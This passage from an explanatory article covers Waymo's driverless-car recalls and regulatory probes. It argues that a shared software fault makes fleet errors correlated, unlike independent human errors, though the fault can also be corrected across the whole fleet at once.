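- In June, it recalled 3,871 cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* counts at least 13 such incidents.
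- In November, it issued two more, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where an officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from it (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

Not every alarming incident is an error of this sort. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still looking into it.

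### One fault in 3,000 cars

Suppose 3,000 drivers each meet ten stopped school buses in a month, and together they wrongly pass one in every thousand. That makes 30 violations, probably by about 30 different people. One was late for work, another was reading a message, and a third had never learned the rule. Fining one of them does little to change how the other 29 drive.

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars meets the same number of buses, and a software fault makes any car drive on in a situation that also comes up once in every thousand encounters. The cars also commit 30 violations, but all from the same fault. An engineer who finds it can prevent the next month's 30. If nobody finds it, and a school opens a new bus stop where that situation arises every morning, the cars will fail there every morning. Two cars with the same software are much more likely to fail in the same situations than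 two human drivers are, so their error consistency is higher.

The ranges in the first table assume that crashes happen independently, which is roughly true of human drivers. But a bad software release could cause a cluster of crashes across a fleet within days. A fleet's past average is therefore a less certain guide to next month than a similar average for a city's drivers, whose habits don't all change at once.

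A driverless fleet can be corrected faster than human drivers can. Waymo's correction for school buses reached every affected car in less than two weeks. After an empty car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company restricted the whole fleet the same day. An instructor could not retrain 3,000 human drivers in an afternoon, and each year's new drivers have to learn from the beginning.

But an update removes a fault from every car only if it works, and Waymo's may not have worked. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining school bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, two months after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the correction was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus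 safety violations*). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. The later incidents may have had another cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish.

Waymo had taken its cars off freeways before the June recall while it worked on a solution, but the problem came back. In November, California barred the cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. The authorities can suspend one person's licence for driving into roadworks, but when cars share a fault they have to consider the whole fleet, including cars that have never been near a construction zone.
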